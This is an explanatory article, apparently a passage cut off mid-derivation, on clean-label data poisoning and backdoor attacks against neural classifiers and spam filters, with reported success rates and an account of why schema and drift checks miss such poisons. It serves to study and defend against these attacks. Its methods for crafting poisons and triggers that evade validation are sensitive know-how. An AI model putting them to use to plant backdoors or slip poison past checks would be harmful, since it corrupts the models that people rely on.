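# Clean-label data poisoning and the limits of data validation in machine learning pipelines

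## Training pipelines and poisoned data with correct labels

Data poisoning changes a machine learning model's behaviour by altering or adding training data. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example carries the label a careful human would give it. A picture labelled "frog" shows a frog and a message labelled "spam" is spam, but a model trained on these examples misclassifies an input the attacker chose beforehand. Shafahi and colleagues introduced clean-label attacks on neural networks in 2018, though the same idea had worked against a spam filter ten years earlier. Companies that retrain models on outside data usually protect them with automatic checks for missing, malformed or unusual values, but a clean-label poison may have none of these faults.

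### From collection to retraining

Teams build production models with a pipeline, a series of steps they repeat whenever they need a new version. For a company's spam filter, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The team collects examples, in this case the messages that reach the company's mail servers.
2. People or programs label them. Users press a "spam" button, staff sort a sample by hand, or other software assigns the labels.
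3. Software validates the batch. It compares the data with a schema (a list of the features expected, with their types, permitted values and required presence) and with the statistics of earlier batches.
4. A training algorithm fits a model to the labelled examples.
5. The team evaluates the model on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training, and compares its score with that of the model now in use.
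6. If the new model does better, the team releases it, often to a small share of the traffic first.
7. The cycle starts again with newer data, either on a schedule or because monitoring shows that accuracy has slipped.

This is close to the order in Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, except that the guide has no labelling step and takes labelled data as given. Engineers use "validation" for both the data on which they tune a model and the comparison between a new model and the old one. Data validation is only step 3, the automated checks on incoming data before training starts.

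Under the guide's rules for step 3, data that breaks the schema should stop the pipeline so that people can investigate. A large change in the data's statistics is a reason to retrain, because it probably means that the world has changed and the model is out of date. These rules make sense for accidents and ordinary change, but they don't account for someone choosing the data to do harm.

MLOps, a contraction of "machine learning" and "operations", is the practice of automating and monitoring all of these steps. At the lowest maturity level Google Cloud describes, data scientists run every step by hand and the company releases a new model perhaps twice a year. One level up, a trigger starts the pipeline, and a model that passes its tests goes into service automatically. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) lists reduced human intervention as a benefit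 of automation. It clearly is one for a spam filter, since spam changes too fast for a manual process to keep up. But it also means that a data scientist may no longer look through each new batch before training, so the pipeline relies on the checks in step 3 instead.

Human inspection probably provided little protection against clean-label poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels, which is close to the result expected from guessing.

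### Wrong labels and correct ones

A crude way to poison a spam filter is to train it on examples with wrong labels, a method called dirty-label poisoning. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the more advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by flagging huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The weakness of this method is that anyone who reads one of the planted examples can see the error. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

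Clean-label poisoning is older than the term. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam that mentions the competitor, its products and its employees. The client's filter then trains on these messages, which are correctly labeled as spam.

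The damage comes from how the filter, an open-source program named SpamBayes, scores words. If a word occurs in a share *s* of all spam and a share *h* of all legitimate mail, its raw spam score is *s*/(*s* + *h*). Suppose the client's training set holds 2,500 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate ones, and the rival's name occurs in ten of the legitimate messages and no spam, so it scores 0. The contractor then sends 50 spam messages containing the name. It now occurs in 50 of 2,550 spam messages (2%) and 10 of 2,500 legitimate ones (0.4%), and its score rises to 0.83. SpamBayes smooths these raw scores before combining them across a message, so the actual increase is smaller, but the score still rises for every word the contractor guesses correctly.

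Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The guessing experiment used 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, well above the 1% in the calculation above.

Correct labels make the attacker's job harder. In a dirty-label attack, only the planted pattern explains the label, so training pushes the model to rely on it. In a clean-label attack, the content already fits the label, as Kirci and Gursoy point out, and the model could learn from the content and ignore the pattern. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but judges them the more realistic threat.

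"Clean" refers only to the label, so a clean-label example can still look altered. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) criticize many published clean-label attacks for allowing changes so large that the images are visibly corrupted. A smeared picture of a frog labelled "frog" still meets the definition, though a person might well remove it from the dataset.

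### One chosen input, or any input with a trigger

The contractor's scheme is a targeted attack: it makes the model misclassify one chosen input, the rival's bid. The attacker never modifies the bid, which the rival writes and sends as usual.

A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. Suppose an advertiser sends out harmless newsletters that all contain the same odd phrase. Readers correctly mark them as legitimate, and the spam filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. Months later, the advertiser puts the phrase into spam. Goldblum and colleagues describe the best-known real demonstration, a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues induced an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign bore a small yellow sticker. Unlike the newsletter scheme, that attack relied on wrong labels,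 which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still treats as the canonical way to plant a backdoor.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, while NIST treats the two as separate categories. NIST's distinction seems more useful to a defender because the attacks require different kinds of access. A backdoor works only if someone gets the trigger into an input after the model is released, whereas a targeted attacker only has to wait for the target input to arrive.

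Other attacks aim to ruin a model altogether. Nelson and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter with emails containing whole dictionaries of ordinary English words, correctly marked as spam. Adding 101 of these emails to 10,000 others was enough to make the filter useless to most people. NIST notes that a general loss of quality usually shows in the standard performance figures, which step 5 of the pipeline already measures. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to notice because they barely change ordinary performance.

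### What the attacker controls

The threat model for clean-label poisoning assumes a fairly limited attacker, who can add or alter some training examples but cannot choose their labels or change the training code. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also place the trigger in inputs to the deployed model.

The clean-label setting deliberately denies the attacker control over labels, which many other poisoning attacks allow. An attacker with that control could simply mislabel a few examples resembling the target, which according to NIST is why researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting. Restrictions like this also match how many organisations get their data. Nelson and colleagues, for example, let their attacker choose an email's body but not its headers, and assumed that the victim would always label the message as spam.

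Assumptions about what the attacker and defender know vary more, and they affect how alarming a result should be. In two of the three targeted attacks that Han and colleagues tested, the attacker knows the exact pretrained network the victim will build on. In the third, the attacker knows the design of the victim's network and the training procedure but not the final weights. The defender in their setting does not know how many examples are poisoned, which attack produced them or which input is the target. The defender does have a small verified set of training examples, each of which an inspector has confirmed to be clean or poisoned. For the image collection in the running example below, this set has 22 images by default, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

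Poison can enter wherever outsiders supply data, and InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, a 2026 overview for practitioners, singles out collection as a particularly exposed stage. Three routes come up again and again:

- With scraped pages, anyone can put a doctored image on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it, or buy an expired domain to which a dataset still points.
- With user submissions, the attacker sends examples straight to the system that learns from them, as the spammers did with Gmail.
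- With third-party feeds, the organisation imports the problem from a supplier; NIST's example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels.

### A running example and its measures

In a standard test case, an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in 10 classes, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. All 500 images come from one class. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker doesn't change the labels.

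Suppose the 500 images show frogs, and the attacker wants the model to classify one photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The poisons' class, frog, is called the base class, and the aeroplane photograph is the target. Han and colleagues ran attacks in exactly this setting, and the last four rows of the table use their figures.

| Measure | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate, ε | Share of training examples the attacker controls | 500 of 50,000, or 1% |
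| Perturbation budget, δ | Largest change allowed to any one feature or pixel of a poisoned example | 8 of 255 levels |
| Attack success rate | Share of trials, or of triggered inputs, in which the model gives the attacker's answer | 15%, 75% and 100% for three targeted attacks, with no defence |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary, unmodified test data | 94.6% to 94.9% under the same three attacks |
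| Recall | Share of the poisons that a detector finds | 482 of 500, or 96%, for one detector against the 75% attack |
| False positives | Clean examples that a detector flags by mistake | 362 of 49,500 for the same detector |

The symbols differ between papers. Han and colleagues write ε for the pixel budget, so their "ε = 8" appears as δ = 8 in the table.

A poison rate of 1% across the whole training set can mean a much higher rate within one class. Here, all 500 poisons are in the frog class, which has 5,000 images, so they make up 10% of that class. Counting examples can also understate how much poisoned content each one contains. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the mail but contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together.

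Han and colleagues measured attack success more finely for backdoors than for targeted attacks. For a backdoor, they put the trigger on the 9,000 test images outside the attacker's class and counted the wrong answers. For a targeted attack, each trial either succeeds or fails, and they ran 20 trials per setting, each with a different pair of base class and target. A reported 0% therefore means no successes in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

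False positives cause the most confusion, because two different percentages have nearly the same name. The detector in the table removed 844 images on average, of which 362 were clean. Those 362 are 0.7% of all 49,500 clean images but 43% of the images removed, and Han and colleagues report the second figure as their false-positive rate. The two figures differ so much because poisoned images are rare. If a detector found all 500 poisons and wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean images, it would remove 495 clean images, nearly half of everything it flagged.

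## How correctly labelled examples change a model

When a neural network classifies an image, its earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, and its final layer weighs the features to choose a class. Each list can be treated as a point in the network's feature space. A person checking a label looks at the picture, but the final layer uses only the features. Most clean-label attacks on images rely on this difference, since an image can look like a frog to a person and still have the features of an aeroplane.

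### Feature collision

In the running example, the attacker has an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base image *b*, and wants the model to misclassify a photograph of an aeroplane, the target *t*. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, search for a poisoned image *p* that solves

*p* = argmin ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

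*f*(*x*) is the feature vector of an image *x*, and argmin means the *x* that makes the sum smallest. Minimising the first term, ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖², brings the poison's features close to those of the aeroplane image *t*. The second term, β‖*x* − *b*‖², penalises changes to the frog photograph *b*, so the poison still looks like a frog and an honest labeller will label it "frog". Raising β keeps the poison closer to the original photograph but makes its features match the aeroplane's less closely.

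The search starts from the frog photograph and alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the aeroplane's, and the second moves every pixel part of the way back to its original value. The final image can be close to the frog photograph in pixels and to the aeroplane in features because *f* is highly nonlinear, and thousands of tiny pixel changes in the right directions can add up to a large change in the features.

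A model trained without the poison would classify the poison as an aeroplane, because its features are almost the same as those of the target, an aeroplane photograph. The victim collects the poison, labels it "frog" and retrains the final layer. Training adjusts the layer's weights, which moves the decision boundary, the surface in feature space that separates frogs from aeroplanes, until the poison is on the frog side. The target usually ends up there too. For a linear layer with weight vector *w*, the scores of the poison *p* and the target *t* can differ by at most ‖*w*‖ · ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖, where *f* maps an image to its features. If that is less than the margin by which the model now classifies the poison as a frog, it also classifies the target as a frog. The target isn't in the training data, so training doesn't penalise the model for misclassifying it.

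This account depends on *f* staying the same while the victim retrains, as it does in the simplest kind of transfer learning. The victim takes a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, keeps its earlier layers fixed and trains only a new final layer. Companies often do this when they have few labelled examples. Popular pretrained networks are public, so the attacker may well know *f* exactly.

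Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They trained a new final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each class and a single poison. They repeated this for 1,099 different target images from the test set, and the attack succeeded every time. The poisoned models misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points in the worst case. The attack worked equally well when they limited each pixel's change to 2 levels out of 255.

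The perfect score is partly due to the size of the task. The final layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so training could always find a boundary that classified every training image correctly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their measurements still support the explanation above, because adding one poison image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

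### Retraining the whole network

A single poison fails when the victim retrains every layer (end-to-end training). The attacker designed the poison to have an aeroplane's features in one particular version of the network, using a quirk in its early layers. When those layers can change too, training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects the quirk. The poison's features move back among the other frogs, the target stays among the aeroplanes, and the boundary hardly moves.

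Shafahi and colleagues got around this by making the poisons harder to separate from the target. They blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, a step they call watermarking, and used about 50 poisons made from 50 different base images. With the overlay at 30% opacity, they made a small CIFAR-10 network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the goal was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs, the attack succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen targets and 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified with the least confidence. The mechanism differs from the one in transfer learning. The boundary still barely moved, but retraining shifted the target's features across it along with those of the poisons.

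In tests on one target, the attack failed whenever any one of its ingredients was removed. Fifty poisons made from the same frog image didn't work, because training on many altered versions of one image teaches a network to ignore the alteration. Poisons with a watermark but no optimisation also failed, as did optimised poisons without a watermark.

Watermarked images also fit the term "clean" only loosely. A 30% overlay can change a pixel by as much as 76 levels out of 255, compared with the limit of 8 in the running example. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a labeller who doesn't know the target would probably miss it, but they concede that their poisoned frogs don't always look clean. The victim network was also weak, with 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, and it started from pretrained weights.

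### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same photographs arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that collides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. An attacker can try to make the poison collide with the target in many networks at once, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found two problems with this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Each image must satisfy so many constraints that a visible likeness of the target starts to appear in it, and the poisons still often fail on a network that the attacker didn't have.

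Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with poisons. The attacker tries to make the target's features a weighted average of the poisons' features:

*f*(*t*) = *c*₁*f*(*p*₁) + … + *c*ₖ*f*(*p*ₖ), where no weight *c* is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when this equation holds, every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class must put the target there too, and that no looser condition guarantees this. Suppose, for example, that the final layer computes a frog score minus an aeroplane score and gives two poisons +1 and +3. A target halfway between them must score +2, so the layer classifies it as a frog too. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights the victim's layer will learn, as long as the layer fits the poisons. The poisons can also be much farther from the target than in a feature collision, so less of the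 target is visible in them.

The convex polytope attack's guarantee holds only in a feature space where the target lies between the poisons. To make this likely in an unknown network, the attacker builds the poisons against several substitute networks trained on similar data. Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitutes of six designs. They trained each victim's final layer on 500 images, including five poisoned images of ships, and used photographs of frogs as targets. Feature collision against the same substitutes never succeeded more than half the time on any victim, while the convex polytope attack came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. The convex polytope attack still worked on some victims that shared no training images with the substitutes.

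*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes a refinement called bullseye polytope. It fixes every weight at 1/*k*, so that the plain average of the *k* poisons falls on the target. This saves the computation needed to search for weights. The central position probably also makes the attack more robust, since a target near the edge of the shape formed by the poisons could easily fall outside it in a slightly different network.

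Polytope attacks, like feature collision, are harder when the victim retrains every layer. In that setting, Zhu and colleagues had almost no success with poisons that surrounded the target only in the final feature space. When the poisons surrounded it at several depths of the network at once, the success rate rose above 60% on victims whose designs were among the substitute models. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, the victim whose design differed most from the substitutes.

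### Planning for the victim's training

Attacks on feature space treat the network as something that holds still. A more general approach is to ask which changes to the training images would produce a model that misclassifies the target, which means taking the training process into account. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another:

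- Outer problem: choose the changes Δ to the poisoned images so that the trained model θ(Δ) has the lowest possible loss on the target with the label "frog".
- Inner problem: θ(Δ) is whatever model the victim gets by minimising the ordinary training loss on the dataset that includes those changes.

To calculate the best pixel changes exactly, an attacker would have to work out how each pixel affects the final model through every step of training, which isn't feasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, approximates this calculation. The attacker simulates two training steps, works out how the pixels affect the result, adjusts them and repeats. Because the attacker doesn't know how far training will have progressed when the model trains on a poisoned example, the method averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. According to Geiping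 and colleagues, MetaPoison was the first attack to work on deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights. They estimate that it takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 complete passes through the training data.

Their own method, gradient matching, is much cheaper. During training, each batch of examples produces a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights in order to reduce the loss. If the attacker could simply insert the aeroplane with the label "frog", its gradient would push the model towards the mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do this but can alter correctly labelled frogs so that their combined gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

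*B*(Δ) = 1 − cos(*g*ₜ, *g*ₚ)

where *g*ₜ is the gradient of the mislabelled target and *g*ₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. *B* is 0 when the two directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. If they agree closely enough, a training step that fits the poisons better also makes the model more likely to call the aeroplane a frog.

Geiping and colleagues prove that training will keep lowering the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the directions stay aligned throughout. The second condition is strong, because the attacker computes the alignment for one fixed set of weights and the victim's weights keep changing. Experiments in the paper suggest that it roughly holds. In a poisoned network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training. In a network trained on clean data it was negative after the early phase, so ordinary training was pushing the model away from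 the mistake.

Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and MetaPoison in 42.5% against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and δ = 16. The bullseye polytope and feature collision objectives, used in the same procedure, succeeded in 3.75% and 1.25% of cases. On a much shallower network with δ = 32, they reached 79% and 53%, so their weakness seems to be specific to deep networks trained from scratch.

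Because the attack needs little computation, it could also be used on much larger datasets. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on one graphics processor, and they estimate that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days. With 0.05% of the images altered and δ = 8, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time. They also sent a version of ImageNet poisoned with a much larger δ of 32 to a commercial service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was the top answer in only one of five runs, but it was among the top five answers in every run.

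Many teams randomly shift, crop and mirror images during training, a practice called data augmentation. When the victim did this and the attacker hadn't planned for it, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poisons.

### Backdoors with correct labels

In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to make the model rely on a trigger even though the rest of the image is already enough to predict the label. The label-consistent attack by Turner, Tsipras and Madry does this by making the rest of the image less useful for predicting the label. As Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the attacker takes images from the base class, say frogs, alters each one slightly to make it harder for a classifier to recognise as a frog, and then adds a small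 patch. A person still sees a frog, but the patch is now the easiest feature for the model to associate with the label. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports a success rate of 86% with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, δ = 16 and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

In a hidden-trigger attack, the trigger, a patch added to an image, never appears in the training data. The attack is a variant of feature collision in which the attacker alters a frog image so that its features match those of an aeroplane image with the patch on it. The victim trains on what look like ordinary frogs, and the attacker shows the patch only after the model is released. In a test under conditions close to those of the original experiment, the attack worked 69% of the time.

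Narcissus, one of the four backdoor attacks that Han and colleagues ran, relies on a carefully designed trigger. The attacker trains a substitute network on a public dataset and images of the base class, then searches for a single pattern that pushes any image strongly towards that class. If the base class is frogs, the pattern acts as an exaggerated sign of a frog, so it reinforces the label instead of competing with the image's content. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training set beyond the base class. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defence, the trigger worked on 91% of test images.

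*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that can use a standard trigger, with the attacker carefully choosing which images to put it on. A typical frog image looks enough like the others for the model to learn its label without the trigger. But some frog images are odd, perhaps because of an unusual angle or background, and are hard for a model to learn. If the attacker puts the trigger on these, the model will use it as a shortcut.

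To find odd images, the attacker runs the base class through a public pretrained network, measures each image's average distance from its nearest neighbours in feature space, and adds the trigger to those with the largest distances. This requires no training and no data from other classes, so it would suit a supplier who contributes only one class of a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that asks people for their own photographs. A malicious user could wear sunglasses in some of them, and the system might later give that user's access rights to anyone in sunglasses.

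Poisoning odd images instead of random ones made the attack succeed much more often. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the whole training set, and trained a ResNet-18. A plain patch worked on 45% of test images when they chose the poisoned images at random and on 92% when they chose odd ones. The rate rose from 61% to 85% for a faint stripe pattern and from 38% to 61% for a second picture blended into the first. The patch still worked on 90% of test images when they poisoned half as many odd images.

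Han and colleagues later ran the same three versions with the code Nguyen's group had released. Without a defence, they measured 90% for the patch and 94% for both the stripes and the blended picture. The patch and stripe results are fairly close to the original ones, but the blended result is far above the original 61%. The dataset, network and poison rate were nominally the same, so the gap probably comes from details of the trigger or the training.

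### What decides whether an attack works

Gaps like this are common. Schwarzschild and colleagues make the most thorough case against taking published success rates at face value. They reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each. The results for three of the attacks were as follows.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor |
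|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Usual training methods, including data augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% |
| δ reduced to 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (already unknown) |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% | not tested |

The table gives 12% and the main text of the same paper gives 19%, but either figure is a steep fall from 88%. Every attack did badly under some ordinary condition, though not always the same one. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object that the original tests were too narrow. Some had only 10 to 50 trials or used a single pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, although success varies a good deal from pair to pair.

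The result for mirrored targets shows another limit of these attacks, which is that the attacker designs the poisons for one exact image. A file uploaded unchanged can match that image, but a car passing a camera looks different every time. Backdoors don't have this limit, because the attacker supplies the trigger with each new input.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many clean-label poisoning methods are not a practical threat, but that some of the recent ones are a cause for concern. Their common benchmark tests every attack with δ = 8 and the same random targets. In transfer learning, the attacker's knowledge of the feature extractor, meaning the pretrained layers that compute the features, had the largest effect. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the victim used the exact network the attacker had, but averaged 8.5% on networks of two other designs.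 A team that builds on an unmodified public network is therefore much more exposed than one that builds on a network outsiders can't obtain.

How the victim trains the model matters nearly as much. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope's success rate fell to about 2%, and only gradient matching, at 26%, was a serious threat. That 26% is an average over three network designs, including 45% on ResNet-18, for which the attacker had made the poisons, and 8% on VGG11, a quite different design. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 rate to 35% by making the poisons against a mixture of designs, so keeping the design secret offers limited protection if the attacker can guess a few likely candidates.

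More poisons also help the attacker, but the poison rate is a poor way to compare attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the label-consistent backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. When they kept the training set at 2,500 images and added poisons, the success rate of feature collision against a known network rose from 23% with 50 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But each class had only 250 images, so an attacker would need to control a whole class to use 250 poisons.

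An attack that poisons a small percentage of a large dataset may still assume that the attacker controls much of one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the 0.05% that Geiping and colleagues poisoned is about half the images in the base class. To see how much an outsider could realistically supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The most common source accounted for between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled such a source might supply 10% of a class, which would be 0.01% of a dataset like ImageNet. An attacker who can post to many sites, or who supplies a whole class under contract, could contribute more.

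Han and colleagues report the most recent attack success rates without a defence. For CIFAR-10, they used the setting of the running example and two larger values of δ. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, they used 250 poisons, again with 20 trials.

| Attack and dataset | How the victim trained | δ = 8 | δ = 16 | δ = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | Transfer learning, network known to the attacker | 15% | 25% | 35% |
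| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | Transfer learning, network known to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Bullseye polytope, Tiny ImageNet | From scratch | 30% | not tested | not tested |

Feature collision succeeded every time against a classifier that told dogs from fish, but it is the weakest attack in the table. De Gaspari and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They examined 200 poisons of each kind and found that nearly all the gradient matching poisons affected the trained model, while a considerable share of the feature collision poisons did not.

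The 75% for gradient matching is well above the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues found with the same number of poisons, the same δ and the same type of network. Han and colleagues say they followed that benchmark, and the gap is a little too wide to be due to chance alone, even with only 20 trials. It seems safer to treat the true rate as somewhere between the two than to rely on either number.

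The lower success rate on Tiny ImageNet, 30%, is better explained by the victim training from scratch than by the dataset's larger size and variety. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested bullseye polytope on Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded in every trial when the victim reused a network known to the attacker and in 44% of trials when the victim trained from scratch. The 30% comes from six successes in 20 trials, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so it is consistent with the 44%. The 30% is also higher than the 2% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because 250 poisons make up half of a Tiny ImageNet class and 500 make up only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class.

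## What data validation checks and why these examples pass

A clean-label poison reaches step 3 of the pipeline, data validation, as a valid record with a correct label. A batch usually contains few such records, so they barely affect its statistics. Google, Amazon and others have published accounts of the software they use at this step, which can be used to estimate how large an attack must be before the checks detect it.

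### Google's schema and drift checks

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams use the same system to check several petabytes of data a day. Google has also released the system as open source under the name TensorFlow Data Validation.

The system first compares each batch with a schema. According to TensorFlow's current documentation, a schema can also set how many values each feature has and what share of examples must include it. The software can draft a schema from existing data, but the documentation strongly advises engineers to review it. In one of the documentation's examples, the software reports the value "Prcard" in a payment-method column because the schema does not list it, even when it occurs in less than 1% of examples. An engineer then decides whether to correct the data or add "Prcard"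 to the schema.

A drift check then compares the batch with an earlier one. For a feature with a fixed list of values, such as the method of payment, let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the shares of value *i* in the two batches. The distance between the batches is the largest change in any one share:

d∞(*p*, *q*) = max |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If cash rises from 40% of payments to 44% and no other share changes by more than that, the distance is 0.04. The software raises an alert when the distance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01. The measure is easy to interpret because a team doesn't need to know any statistics to decide how much any one value's share can change before it wants an alert.

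The current software uses d∞ only for features with a fixed list of values. For numeric features it uses an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two histograms and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). TensorFlow's guide advises teams to find a suitable threshold through experiment and their knowledge of the data. Statistics specific to images and text are off by default.

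TensorFlow's examples use a threshold of 0.01, while Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, the reference page for a version built into the BigQuery data warehouse, gives a default of 0.3 for every feature. A team that keeps this default gets no alert about the method of payment until some value's share has changed by more than 30 percentage points. The BigQuery function also doesn't check data against a schema, so the team needs to arrange that separately.

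### Tools for engineering faults

The stated purpose of these tools is to find mistakes. *TensorFlow Data Validation* (Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2020) presents the software as a response to data errors that lower model quality. The benefits the paper lists are early detection of errors, better models and fewer engineering hours spent on debugging.

Amazon's open-source library Deequ has a similar purpose. Engineers write down what they assume about their data, and the library tests every batch against these assumptions. In 2018, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, in *Deequ*, illustrated this with a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. Their test requires that:

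- no row lacks a genre, a film's identifier or a record of whether the user clicked;
- each trailer lasts between 30 and 300 seconds;
- every genre already occurs in the training data, in roughly the same proportion;
- the number of different films does not exceed the number in the catalogue.

The limit on length would catch an accidental switch from seconds to milliseconds, or software that fills in missing lengths with zeros. If a batch fails, the pipeline can stop, quarantine the data and notify an engineer. Deequ and its Python version, PyDeequ, can also suggest constraints after profiling a dataset. But these constraints describe the data a team already has, and a clean-label attacker tries to produce more data of the same kind.

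The focus on mistakes can extend to how bad data is defined. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) studies recommendation systems at a large technology company, where each dataset has more than 20,000 features. It treats each day's data as one partition and defines a partition as corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse the next day. An engineer sets the threshold, such as a 5% fall in accuracy from the average of the past seven days.

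A successful targeted poison does not meet this definition, because the model's overall performance stays the same. If a validation system raised an alert on the poisoned partition, Shankar and colleagues would have to count the alert as a false positive, which would lower the system's precision. A team that tunes its alerts to this definition may therefore remove those that could reveal a targeted attack.

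The definition suits their problem well enough, because with so many features, some are almost always broken, and most of the breakages don't matter. Blocking every faulty partition would leave the company with an outdated model. Shankar and colleagues wanted to block only the partitions that would do noticeable harm. Their system, GATE, had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier method.

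*Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 paper by Amazon researchers Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, points out that checks that ignore the model will miss some harmful changes and flag harmless ones. Its example of a missed change is adversarial, with users replacing letters with digits to get past a filter for adult language. The example concerns inputs to a finished model, not its training data, but a schema check fails in both cases because the values are valid and the harm depends on how a particular model responds to them.

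### How far a small share can move the statistics

Suppose an attacker replaces a share ε of a batch. Let *r* be the distribution of the examples the attacker leaves alone, *b* the distribution of the originals that the attacker removes and *g* the distribution of the poisons. Before and after the attack, the whole batch has the distributions

*p* = (1 − ε)*r* + ε*b* and *p*′ = (1 − ε)*r* + ε*g*

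so the attack changes the batch by *p*′ − *p* = ε(*g* − *b*). For any value or range of values, *b* and *g* are shares between 0 and 1, which means that their difference can't be larger than 1. The share of the whole batch in that range therefore changes by at most ε, however strange the poisons are.

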